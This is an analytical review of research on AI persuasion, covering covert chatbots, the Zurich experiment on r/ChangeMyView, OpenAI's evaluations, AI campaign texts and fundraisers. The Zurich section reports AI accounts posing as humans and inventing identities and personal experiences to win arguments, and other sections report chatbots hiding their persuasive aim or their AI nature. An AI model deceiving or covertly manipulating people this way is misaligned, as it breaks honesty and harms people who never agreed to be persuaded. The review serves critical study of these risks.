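The open conversation's effect was probably larger because it was measured soon afterward. If the 0.36 faded as much in a month as GPT-4o's effect did in the experiment with 76,977 UK adults, it would fall to between 0.13 and 0.15, still about four times the covert effect. Some of the 0.36 may also be a demand effect, which can't have raised the covert effect among people who never noticed the chatbot's opinions. The real difference in how far people changed their minds may therefore be less than tenfold.

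### The same people met the argument differently

All the participants were recruited strangers. Kalla randomly assigned them to the three groups, so the gap between 0.034 and 0.36 is due to how they encountered the argument rather than to differences between the people in each group.

People in the third group, who were similar to those given the covert chatbot, changed their minds about the policy when an AI argued with them directly. That also rules out the possibility that the covert chatbot failed because participants were unusually stubborn or because nobody could be persuaded on this policy.

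Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This criticism also applies to *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier paper he co-wrote, which found across 19,145 participants that AI models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. In its first experiment, researchers had members of an online panel talk to a chatbot for up to 500 seconds about a subject the researchers chose, either the minimum wage or college fees for immigrants without legal status.

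However, "how people encountered the argument" covers several differences between the groups. The third group's conversation was open about its purpose, dealt only with the policy, and probably contained far more argument than most of the first group ever saw. Two more groups would have helped separate these differences. One could have used a chatbot that announced its aim but waited for the subject to come up, and the other could have been assigned to discuss the policy with an AI that hid its aim. The petition experiments came close to the second design, and their AI still got many more people to sign, so secrecy alone is unlikely to have stopped the covert chatbot from persuading people.

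Participants used a chatbot built for the study, which could have affected the result in either direction. If they took most of their questions to another assistant, Kalla's chatbot had fewer opportunities to persuade them than a company would have with its own popular product, but it had more opportunities if being in a study made them use it more than they otherwise would have.

### Too few arguments or too little effect

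The covert chatbot could have failed because people rarely discussed the policy with it, or because they did discuss it and were unmoved. Suppose that a tenth of the group had the equivalent of one open conversation and everyone else stayed the same. The average effect across the group would be

0.10 × 0.36 = 0.036

This is almost exactly what Kalla found, and it would mean that the chatbot was as persuasive as ever but seldom made its argument. If half the group met the argument, the effect on those people would have to be only about 0.07, a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The main problem would then be that they heard the argument and mostly ignored it.

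Choosing between these accounts requires knowing how often the subject came up and how much persuasive text people saw. Neither figure is in the abstract.

Other evidence makes rare exposure plausible. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University, cites surveys in which 8 to 40 per cent of US adults had used AI for election-related information, depending on how the survey worded the question. Those figures include any question about an election, but a particular economic policy is a much narrower subject, and many people could easily go eight weeks without mentioning it to a chatbot.

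Researchers have also studied resistance to persuasion, mostly by warning people. In an experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party reduced the model's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, and people who saw it argued back more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested 1,500 UK adults and found that a chatbot persuaded them less if they knew it was trying to. But *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, found that such a warning made no detectable difference.

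These findings don't help explain Kalla's result, because the people who knew that an AI was trying to persuade them were in the third group, which changed its mind the most. Wariness could explain why the covert chatbot did poorly only if many people noticed that it was trying to persuade them and held that against it.

Inattention is a more likely form of resistance. Someone who asks for help with a letter about a tax bill might skip a sentence on whether the tax is a good idea. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), by Zhongren Chen, Kalla and colleagues, divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Someone who skips the sentence never receives the message, even though it was on the screen. A covert chatbot also has to be brief, since five paragraphs on tax policy in reply to a question about a letter would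 reveal that it was trying to persuade. In the comparison with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI lost much of its advantage when they made it write less, so brevity probably made the chatbot less persuasive here too.

Hidden persuasion is easier when it concerns what the user came to discuss. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had participants choose an e-book using either a search engine or an AI, without telling them that some titles were being promoted. Every participant had to look at books, so the promotion was always relevant to their task. Kalla's result is therefore weak evidence about hidden advertising, and it may not apply to someone who asks a chatbot how to vote.

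An average effect of one percentage point could still be harmful. If the effect is real, a company with 10 million users could change about 100,000 answers without any of those people agreeing to a debate. An ordinary campaign would have to pay to reach them. But the covert chatbot always took the side opposite the user's, so it could try to convert everyone. A company promoting one side of an issue would probably have a smaller overall effect, because some of its users would already agree.

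### The dispute over missing persuasion

Nine days before Kalla posted his results, Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the success of persuasive AI in experiments was not visible in the world. He accepts that AI models now beat expert human persuaders in studies. But he points out that any political campaign or intelligence agency can use such models, and argues that if they worked as well in practice, there should be signs of it by now. He finds none. In the subtitle of the version on his own blog, he writes that AIs "can't make you listen".

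He thinks this matters beyond elections. AI has made rapid progress on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and researchers want to know whether that progress extends to vaguer tasks, such as doing good research. Persuasion is one of these vaguer tasks, and there is evidence about it from both experiments and real-world events. If AI persuades well in experiments but badly outside them, evaluations of other vague tasks may also be misleading.

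Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who studies the effects of AI on society, had made a more cautious version of the case in September in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He agrees that the models are persuasive but calls this the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects such obstacles to limit good uses of persuasive AI, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as bad ones.

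Simon also cites a cost estimate by Chen and colleagues. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that persuading one voter cost between $48 and $75 with an AI, compared with $100 by traditional campaign methods. The saving is useful but much smaller than the price of the conversation alone would suggest, because a model can write an argument for almost nothing but a campaign still has to pay to put it in front of a voter. In 2025 the researchers also judged that traditional methods were easier to use on a large scale.

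The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 seem to support the sceptics. According to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026), campaigns and their supporters spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. More than 90 per cent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. A programmer in Texas remembered thinking such advertisements were obviously fake, but he couldn't recall what was in them.

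This is weak evidence about conversational AI, though, because the advertisements were videos, which can't answer a voter's objections. Chatbots do that well. The Democrats also won by a landslide that many polls had predicted, and the losing candidates might have lost by more without the advertisements.

Foreign influence campaigns fit Simon's point about attention more closely. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the research firm Graphika examined three China-linked groups of accounts on X. The accounts drew most of their attention from within their own circles, much as the Village's agents had advertised largely to people who already followed them. Saifuddin Ahmed, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, said reach was the first hurdle and most small operations were likely to fail at it.

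### Undetected or not yet tried

One reply to Tadepalli is that AI may already be changing minds without anyone noticing. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts to influence the midterms might come to light only much later, and that people who had been targeted had a reason to keep quiet. Election results are also too crude to reveal a small effect. If a chatbot led one voter in 100 to switch from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two points, and an analyst could attribute that to the economy, a bad debate or polling error.

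A chatbot could also affect voters in a way people don't usually think of as persuasion, by making them surer of what they already believe. In the last days before the midterms, the Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask their own accounts the same election questions with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, the answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. These results are preliminary, according to CITP Blog, and they measure the slant of the answers, not any change in the users. If such answers do affect people, they would mostly reinforce existing views, and a study that looked only for voters who had changed sides would miss that effect.

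The other reply is that few people have tried, and a tool that hardly anyone uses can't have much effect on an election, however well it works. Katie Harbath, a political consultant, said that campaigns using AI to text voters were "still very much in the experimental stage", according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Republican strategists told NHPR much the same about AI-generated advertisements.

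Both replies are reasonable answers to an argument from silence, but they are much less effective against Kalla's experiment. Kalla gave people the tool himself and measured their views, so his result doesn't depend on a campaign adopting the tool or on inferring its effect from an election. In the one setting he tested, a persuasive AI was in use for eight weeks and had little effect.

However, Kalla tested a chatbot that only replies to users. An agent that sends the first message can raise any subject, though the recipient can ignore it. People may also come to ask chatbots more of their political questions. That would make covert persuasion more effective if rare exposure explains most of Kalla's result, but it would make much less difference if people heard the argument and were not persuaded.

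## Undisclosed AI accounts in a Reddit debate forum

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so a persuasive AI there doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up, as Kalla's chatbot did, or get a stranger to open an email. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in the forum without telling its users or moderators. They wanted to measure persuasion among unpaid people who didn't know they were in a study.

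### How a poster awards a delta

The forum had about 211,000 subscribers when *Winning Arguments* (2016) described it, and 3.8 million by 2025. People who post there accept that they may be wrong or want help changing their view. Direct replies must challenge or question some part of the post. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta" (Δ) and explains how and why their view changed. A program called DeltaBot confirms each delta and keeps a leaderboard.

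A delta doesn't require a complete change of mind. In one exchange, a poster argued that teachers of high-demand subjects should earn more. The poster gave one delta to someone who raised factors missing from the original argument, and another to someone who suggested paying all teachers more.

### The Zurich experiment

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), explains how the system chose and answered posts. A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. A computer then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three types of reply:

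- **Generic:** GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the same models also got the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, as another model had guessed them from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community-aligned:** a version of GPT-4o, further trained on comments that had earned deltas, wrote in the style of the forum.

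The system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content. The account then posted the winning reply, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
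| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Direct replies by humans | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The draft therefore claims that the AI replies were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. It also reports that the generic replies did better than about 98 per cent of individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment, and better than 96 per cent of a smaller group who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

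The AI accounts also invented personal histories. *META*, the moderators' announcement to the forum (CMV Mod Team, 2025), lists accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient treated badly by a foreign hospital.

Sources differ on the number of comments. The draft, written while the experiment was still running, covers replies to 1,061 posts. The archive the moderators later released contains 1,532 comments, and The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* puts the number at more than 1,700.

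### How far to trust the delta rates

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three types of AI reply, so comparisons between those types are fairly sound. Personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, and with about 160 posts in each group, the margin of error was roughly 8 points either way. The experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no real evidence that searching people's histories made the AI more persuasive.

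The comparison with humans is much weaker, because nobody randomly assigned posts to human writers. The human figure of 2.7 per cent includes every direct reply, however careless, whereas each AI reply was chosen from 16 candidates before anyone saw it. The AI accounts also skipped posts about recent events, and it is unclear from the draft whether the human figure leaves these out too. Replying quickly could have helped the AI, but the researchers report that their results held when they accounted for reply timing.

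Other differences favoured the humans. They could choose posts on subjects they knew well, and their replies counted as successful if a delta came at any point in the discussion that followed. The AI accounts' 1,532 released comments are spread over 1,515 discussions, so the accounts must almost never have replied to a poster who argued back.

The researchers also dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478 of the original 1,061. People who delete a post may be less likely to have awarded a delta, in which case leaving them out raises the success rate. Suppose that deletions affected the three groups equally and that none of the deleted posts had produced a delta. The rate for personalised replies would then be

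18.0% × 478 ÷ 1,061 ≈ 8.1%

and the community-aligned replies would fall to about 4.1 per cent. Both are still above the human figure, which might itself fall if it leaves out deleted posts. Deletions alone probably don't explain the AI's lead, but they could account for more than half of its apparent success.

A more basic problem is that the researchers didn't set aside a random group of posts for the AI to ignore, so there is no way to know how many posters would have changed their minds anyway. If a post gets 20 direct replies from humans, and each has a 2.7 per cent chance of a delta, those replies earn an average of 0.54 deltas in total. An AI that makes the obvious objection within 15 minutes may earn a delta that a person would have earned an hour later. That delta would count as a success for the AI even though no more minds had changed than usual. The panel experiments avoid this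 mistake by using control groups.

The draft is only an extended abstract, and the researchers never published a full paper that outsiders could check. To their credit, they registered their plans in advance. The figures are reasonable evidence that people in this forum often gave deltas to AI replies, but poor evidence that AI is six times as persuasive as a human.

### Objections and consequences

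The researchers told the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, about the experiment on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked, because the forum bans undisclosed AI and people don't go there "to be experimented upon". The moderators also objected to the use of people's posting histories and to the invented identities. They said that the ethics committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it.

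Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", as Ho (2025) reported, and its chief legal officer said it was morally and legally wrong. The technology news site 404 Media reported that Reddit was making formal legal demands against the researchers. Reddit also banned the accounts.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but argued in a statement quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said that the setting was ethical because posters ask for arguments against their views, and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

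The researchers were right that a warning on each comment would have changed what they were measuring. But they could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting individual posters. The moderators would have refused, and that was as much an obstacle as any scientific difficulty. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the team is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand.

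The University of Zurich gave the study's principal investigator a formal warning. Its ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice was not binding. The university initially told the moderators that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. The university later said the researchers had decided "of their own accord" not to publish, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The committee now intends to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities before the studies begin.

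Sarah Gilbert, research director of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, feared that people would stop trusting that they were arguing with other humans. That would harm the forum and make the experiment hard to repeat, since posters who suspect every fluent reply may respond differently from those of early 2025. Such doubts already affect research. *I understand your perspective* (2026) uses an archive of forum posts from before 2016 because its authors could be certain that no language model had written any of them.

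Some users also asked whether all the posters in the Zurich experiment were human. The researchers had reported that no user ever voiced a suspicion that the experiment's comments came from an AI. The archive contains comments from 33 of the experiment's accounts, but only 13 were still active when the moderators published their list. Reddit had removed the others for breaking its terms of service, though it may not have identified them as AI.

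### What the accounts wrote

With Reddit's permission, the moderators released the AI comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 1,532 of them to study how the accounts argued. Kokil Jaidka works at the National University of Singapore, and Saifuddin Ahmed is the researcher CNA quoted on influence campaigns.

Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label each comment for references to identity, claims to authority, agreement or disagreement with the other person, and eight kinds of faulty reasoning, such as judging how common something is from one vivid case. Two people checked 400 of the labels for faulty reasoning and agreed with about 95 per cent of them. That figure is probably a little high, as Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge, because they had used the same 400 examples to improve the model's instructions. The checkers also saw the model's labels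 instead of labelling the comments from scratch, which makes agreement easier.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Agreement or a concession | 72.6% |
| Appeal to an outside source, such as a law or a report | 74.8% |
| Claim to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Reference to someone's identity | 46.1% |
| Claim to an identity of its own | 42.9% |
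| Claim to formal qualifications | 3.9% |

If the labels are right, 64.7 per cent of the comments relied on personal experience, which a language model does not have. The examples that angered the moderators were extreme, but inventing personal experience was common. The accounts seldom posed as formally qualified experts and much more often claimed to know the subject first-hand.

The forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, so finding disagreement in 93.3 per cent of the comments mostly shows that the accounts followed that rule. The 46.1 per cent figure is meant to count references to the poster's own identity, but the paper's examples include a comment that only mentions teenagers and another about American tourists. The figure therefore probably overstates how often the accounts addressed posters' personal characteristics.

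Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI accounts argued very differently from humans, who usually don't claim authority and who balance agreement and disagreement more evenly. But they took the human figures from earlier papers rather than from the same discussions, and they say a direct comparison is still needed. Some of the difference could be due to the topics or the type of comment, since only direct replies to the original post have to disagree.

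They are also particularly concerned about confirmation bias, which here means dismissing evidence against one's own position. But by their own count it was only the fifth most common of the eight faults, appearing in 24.4 per cent of comments. The most common, reliance on vivid cases, appeared in 43.8 per cent.

The analysis didn't compare comments that earned deltas with comments that didn't, so it can't show which tactics worked, including whether invented experiences persuaded people. The archive also doesn't identify which of the three groups each comment belonged to, so it can't show whether the personalised replies contained more invented experiences than the generic ones.

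### OpenAI's test on the same forum

The moderators argued that the Zurich researchers could have used a more ethical design, and pointed to OpenAI, which had tested its models on a copy of the forum's discussions without posting anything there. OpenAI (2024) describes the procedure in the system card, or safety report, for its o1 model, and OpenAI (2025) repeated it for o3-mini.

OpenAI collected old posts and persuasive human replies to them, then had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters read a post with one reply, from either a person or a model, and scored the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, giving 3,000 ratings in total. OpenAI reported the result as a percentile, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all scored between about 80 and 90 per cent.

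This is lower than the 98th percentile that generic replies reached in the Zurich study, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI compared individual replies, while the Zurich researchers compared the average success of their AI replies with the averages of individual users. A writer can have a better average than nearly everyone else and still lose to many individual replies. OpenAI's human replies were also a tougher standard than the Zurich baseline, because the company had picked persuasive ones.

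| | Zurich experiment | OpenAI's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | The person who had posted the opinion | A rater reading someone else's opinion |
| What they knew | Not that there was a study, or that the reply came from an AI | That their task was to rate persuasiveness |
| Why they read the reply | They had asked for arguments | It was their task |
| What counted as success | A delta | A higher score than a human reply |
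| Human comparison | All direct replies, mostly to other posts | Selected persuasive replies to the same set of posts |

The biggest difference is that posters in the forum were judging arguments against their own views. A rater who already thinks guests should take off their shoes can give top marks to an argument for doing so without changing their mind. Raters may also reward clear structure and confident prose that would irritate someone who disagreed. The forum was a harder test because posters had to admit in public that a stranger had a point.

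OpenAI's method had some advantages. Its raters judged human and AI replies to the same posts, and nobody had to deceive a forum. But its models may have been trained on some of those old discussions, because OpenAI has an agreement to train on Reddit's content. A model trained on a winning reply could produce something similar. The Zurich accounts answered new posts, so their models couldn't have learned the replies in training.

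Both results suggest that models of that period wrote more persuasive replies than most people in the forum, but neither shows what today's models can do. OpenAI has since changed the role of persuasion in its safety rules. When it tested o1 and o3-mini, persuasion was one of four risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, and it could not release a model that still scored "high" on any of them after safety measures. Both models scored "medium" for persuasion.

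In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, so a high persuasion score no longer blocks a release. The company said it would instead address the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader matter for society and regulators. The larger 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers, which included OpenAI models, came from outside the company.

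### People who ask for an argument

The posters in the Zurich experiment count as uninvolved people because they didn't know about the study, which rules out demand effects, and nobody paid them to read. In these respects the experiment is closer to ordinary life than any panel study.

But the posters had already done the hardest part of a persuader's work. They had chosen a subject, written down their opinion, admitted that it might be wrong and asked for objections. Most people who get a message from an AI agent have done none of this. Just under 3 per cent of the people whom the agent ColonistOne emailed wrote back. If 18 per cent of those who replied had then changed their minds, the result over everyone contacted would be

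0.03 × 0.18 ≈ 0.005

or about one person in 200. Even this assumes that people who answer an unexpected email are as open to persuasion as people who post in a forum called ChangeMyView.

The posters also chose which opinions to put up for debate. Someone who is unsure about teachers' pay may post about that and keep quiet about abortion or their religion. A high success rate in changing opinions people volunteer for debate doesn't imply a similar rate for opinions they would rather not discuss, which are often the ones campaigns want to change.

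Deltas are an imperfect measure of persuasion even within the forum. They record what posters declared, not how far their opinions moved or how long the change lasted. A poster may give one out of politeness, or because the forum admires people who concede a good point. This resembles a demand effect, but the pressure comes from the community rather than the researchers. Deltas can also miss persuasion when a poster is too proud to award one or has a change of mind a week later, and the researchers didn't count people who read the discussion without having started it.

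The delta rates are also a doubtful guide to how an honest agent would do, because no group of accounts in the experiment identified themselves as AI. Even if an AI label doesn't in itself make a message less persuasive, an agent that carries one can't claim to be a 15-year-old victim of abuse. If such stories earned many of the deltas, an honest agent would have earned fewer, even from people who had asked to be argued with.

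## AI messages sent cold to legislators, customers and voters

The posters on r/ChangeMyView had invited strangers to argue with them, but most people who hear from an AI agent didn't ask to be contacted. Researchers began studying how such people respond before today's agents existed. In two early field experiments, machines and humans contacted similar groups, which allowed a fairer comparison than the Zurich study did.

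### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model. Undergraduates wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health, policing and taxes. GPT-3 learned from 12 of these and produced 100 new letters for each side of each issue. A program then sent 32,398 emails to roughly 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and AI letters (Kreps and Kriner, *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Brookings).

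*Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023) reported that the legislators answered 15.4 per cent of the letters written by GPT-3 and 17.3 per cent of those written by students. GPT-3's letters matched the students' on gun control and health, and did slightly better on education, though that difference could be chance. They trailed by about 4 percentage points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

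Some legislators told the researchers afterwards how they spot fake letters. One letter came from a "Rebecca Johnson" who described herself as a single father. Other letters lacked local detail, and a few legislators represent so few people that an unfamiliar name made them suspicious.

The legislators were uninvolved, but answering voters is part of their job, and both kinds of letter looked like mail from voters. That probably explains much of why they replied more than five times as often as the researchers ColonistOne emailed. A reply also doesn't mean the legislator agreed with the letter.

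The 1.9-point gap reflects only differences in the text of the emails. Legislators weren't told that an AI had written to them, so the gap doesn't measure how they feel about hearing from one. GPT-3 supplied only the text, while Kreps and Kriner provided the addresses and the program that sent the emails. Five years later, the Village's Claude models had to find their own addresses and made most of them up.

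A current model would make fewer mistakes, so the gap might be smaller today. Reply rates may also have fallen. Kreps and Kriner expected officials to give written messages less weight as AI letters multiplied, and officials who distrust their mail may answer fewer real voters too.

### Sales calls with and without a warning

Xueming Luo of Temple University and three colleagues tested how people respond when they know they are talking to a machine. In their experiment, described in *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), more than 6,200 customers got sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. The customers already had a relationship with the financial services company that called them, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019). Some never learned that the caller was a chatbot, while others learned it at the start of the call, after the conversation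 or after buying something.

When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start, the purchase rate fell by about 80 per cent. For every 100 sales it made without disclosing this, it would have made about 20 with disclosure from the same number of calls, roughly as many as an inexperienced worker.

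Hang-ups don't explain the drop, because it remained when the researchers accounted for them. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, had shorter calls, and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

A later experiment, reported in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found no such penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. It told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was human, and the two groups changed their opinions by about the same amount.

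The settings were very different, since the participants were paid panel members who only had to give an opinion, while Luo's customers were deciding whether to spend money and could keep the call short. The date may also matter. Luo and his colleagues found that customers with experience of AI minded the disclosure less, and many more people had used a chatbot by December 2024, when the Claude experiment took place. That finding is a reason to doubt that the penalty would still be as large as 80 per cent, although in Fox School of Business' *Chatbots can help improve sales…provided you don’t reveal it’s a chatbot* (2020), Luo cited *The Terminator* as a sign that people have always been wary of robots.

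Identifying the chatbot later in the call also reduced the loss, but not everyone can delay disclosure. North Dakota and California, for example, require campaigns that text voters with a virtual assistant to say so in the first message.

### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

Marty Santalucia is a partner at Vector Political, a Democratic firm that trains AI agents to text voters. Before the US midterms of November 2026, he told CBS News that the firm had sent over 3 million texts, which had led to over 35,000 conversations. That is about 1.2 conversations per 100 texts.

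The rate is the number of conversations per 100 texts, which can differ from the share of people who replied because a campaign can text the same person several times. If a campaign texts only one voter, who ignores four texts and answers the fifth, the rate is 20 conversations per 100 texts, even though everyone it texted replied.

NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* has two figures from one firm that show how much a response rate can depend on what is counted. About 5 to 10 per cent of people respond, but 2.5 million texts produced only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 per 100 texts. Both figures could be right if voters got several texts each. For example, if 5 per cent of people responded and that made 30,000 conversations, the firm would have texted 600,000 people about four times each. The higher figure might also include people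 who replied only to stop the messages. Choosing between these explanations would require the number of people contacted.

The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, gave a clearer figure. It sent voters 23,000 texts using AI, and about 400 recipients had a conversation with the agent. If nobody got more than one text, 1.7 per cent of recipients engaged. The campaign says it told voters at the start that they were texting with a chatbot, so this rate applies to messages that disclose the use of AI.

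The AI may not be the reason people reply. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone answers. CBS News describes the AI agent as sending the first text itself, so practice may vary. When a human writes it, the reply rate depends on the opening line, the campaign's list of numbers and how tired voters are of political texts. One woman in Cleveland told NPR she got up to five a day. Apple's phones can also filter such messages out of the main inbox.

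Most states don't require campaigns to disclose that a text comes from an AI, but Convos, a company that supplies texting agents, encourages its clients to disclose it. In Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, co-founder Andrew Missey says that some people are more willing to reply and talk for longer when they know they are texting with an AI. Luo found the opposite, and Missey's claim is an anecdote from someone selling the product.

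Disclosure can also be vague. In a Convos demonstration that CBS News tried, the program introduced itself as "an Agent from the Trump 2024 team", which could equally describe a human volunteer. In another demonstration, when the reporter asked whether a campaign worker was replying, the program said it was a digital assistant.

### From conversations to votes

The companies measure engagement in detail. Santalucia said that 10 to 20 per cent of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, though someone texting between chores could take an hour to exchange a few messages. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (eager to work on the campaign). The score could help a campaign decide whom to contact again, but it doesn't show whether the conversation changed anyone's mind, because a voter who scores 90 may already have been a supporter.

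Nobody seems to have published a randomised trial of AI campaign texts that measured votes or attitudes. *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (Northeastern Global News, 2026) describes a trial of ordinary texts. During the 2018 midterms, researchers working with the non-profit Vote.org randomly assigned about 7.1 million people to get either texts encouraging them to vote or no texts. They then checked voter records rather than relying on people's memory or honesty.

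The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people contacted. Texts that only told people to vote early led people to vote sooner but did not increase the number who voted. A researcher who counted only early votes would have judged those texts a success.

An AI would have to be very effective in conversation to match this through conversations alone. If 1.7 per cent of voters talk to it, each conversation would have to raise the chance of voting by

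0.25 ÷ 0.017 ≈ 15 percentage points

An AI campaign's opening text could also lead some people to vote even if they never reply, as the ordinary texts presumably did. To learn whether the conversations increase turnout further, a campaign would have to compare AI texts with ordinary texts as well as with no text.

The sums are similar for changing people's minds. CBS News describes an experiment, published in *Nature*, in which American participants talked to chatbots that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in the 2024 election. The participants knew that they were talking to an AI. When the conversation was about policy, the pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump supporters nearly 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. If 1.7 per cent of the people a campaign texted had such a conversation and responded in the same way, the average change would be

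0.017 × 4 ≈ 0.07 points

This number would be large only if the people who answer a campaign's text were many times easier to persuade than those participants.

Voters can also learn from a chatbot without changing their party loyalties. Semra Sevi and her colleagues invited nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35 to discuss their priorities with a chatbot that explained where the parties stood. Macdonald (2026) reports that participants learned a lot from these long conversations but were no more likely to take up a party as a result. The chatbot was designed to inform people, so the result doesn't show that a partisan one would fail to win them over.

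### Donors who already knew the sender

In the summer of 2024, William & Mary, a university in Virginia, tried an AI fundraiser from the start-up Givzey on 45 of its donors. About 9 per cent either engaged with it or made a gift. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The A.I. That's Already Raising Money* (2024) describes the system, which had a human-looking avatar and sent texts and emails. Staff checked some of these messages first. Donors had to opt in, and the university made clear to them that the fundraiser wasn't a real person.

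Nine per cent of 45 is four people, so one person more or fewer would have changed the rate by over 2 percentage points. The university's fundraiser, Meghan Palombo, called the group "a really small subset".

Givzey tested the system on 119 donors across William & Mary and the College of Charleston and counted 13 gifts totaling $3,400. The average gift was about $260, compared with $30 in the Village's second fundraiser. Givzey's donors had a history with the college that was asking, while the Village's agents were raising money for a charity they had just picked, so the difference should not be credited to the AI.

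Some of the 13 might have given anyway. Dan Frezza, who runs fundraising at Charleston, wanted to know how the results would compare with "what a normal world would have otherwise looked like". The pilot couldn't show this because it had no comparison group of similar donors who heard from a person or from nobody. If the 1,000 donors each institution planned to include gave at the same rate, they would give about $28,600. Givzey hoped to charge between $15,000 and $20,000 once it had grown, so an institution would make no profit if half of those who gave would have done so without the system.

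### What people think of a chatbot that contacts them

Reply counts don't measure what people who didn't reply thought of the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked people directly, using panels of 1,800 each in the United States and the United Kingdom.

Participants first named a political issue that mattered to them. They then read about a campaign that took a different position and wanted to talk to them about it. The researchers randomly varied two details of this description. The campaign would use either a human or an AI chatbot, and it aimed either to inform people or to persuade them. Participants then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 7. This is how much the ratings differed when the campaign used a chatbot:

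| What participants rated | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 |
| Acceptability of the contact | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 |
| Threat to their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 |

People disapproved of the chatbot and thought less of the organisation behind it, but they were about as willing to talk to it as to a human. The differences in willingness could easily be due to chance.

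Average willingness to talk to an opposing campaign was 3.58 in the United States and 3.80 in the United Kingdom, so it could have fallen a long way before reaching 1. It did fall by 0.23 in the United Kingdom when the campaign openly aimed to persuade. These figures cast some doubt on Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's suggestion that a chatbot had little room to put people off because few wanted to talk in the first place. Perhaps people cared more about what the campaign wanted than about whether a chatbot would do the talking.

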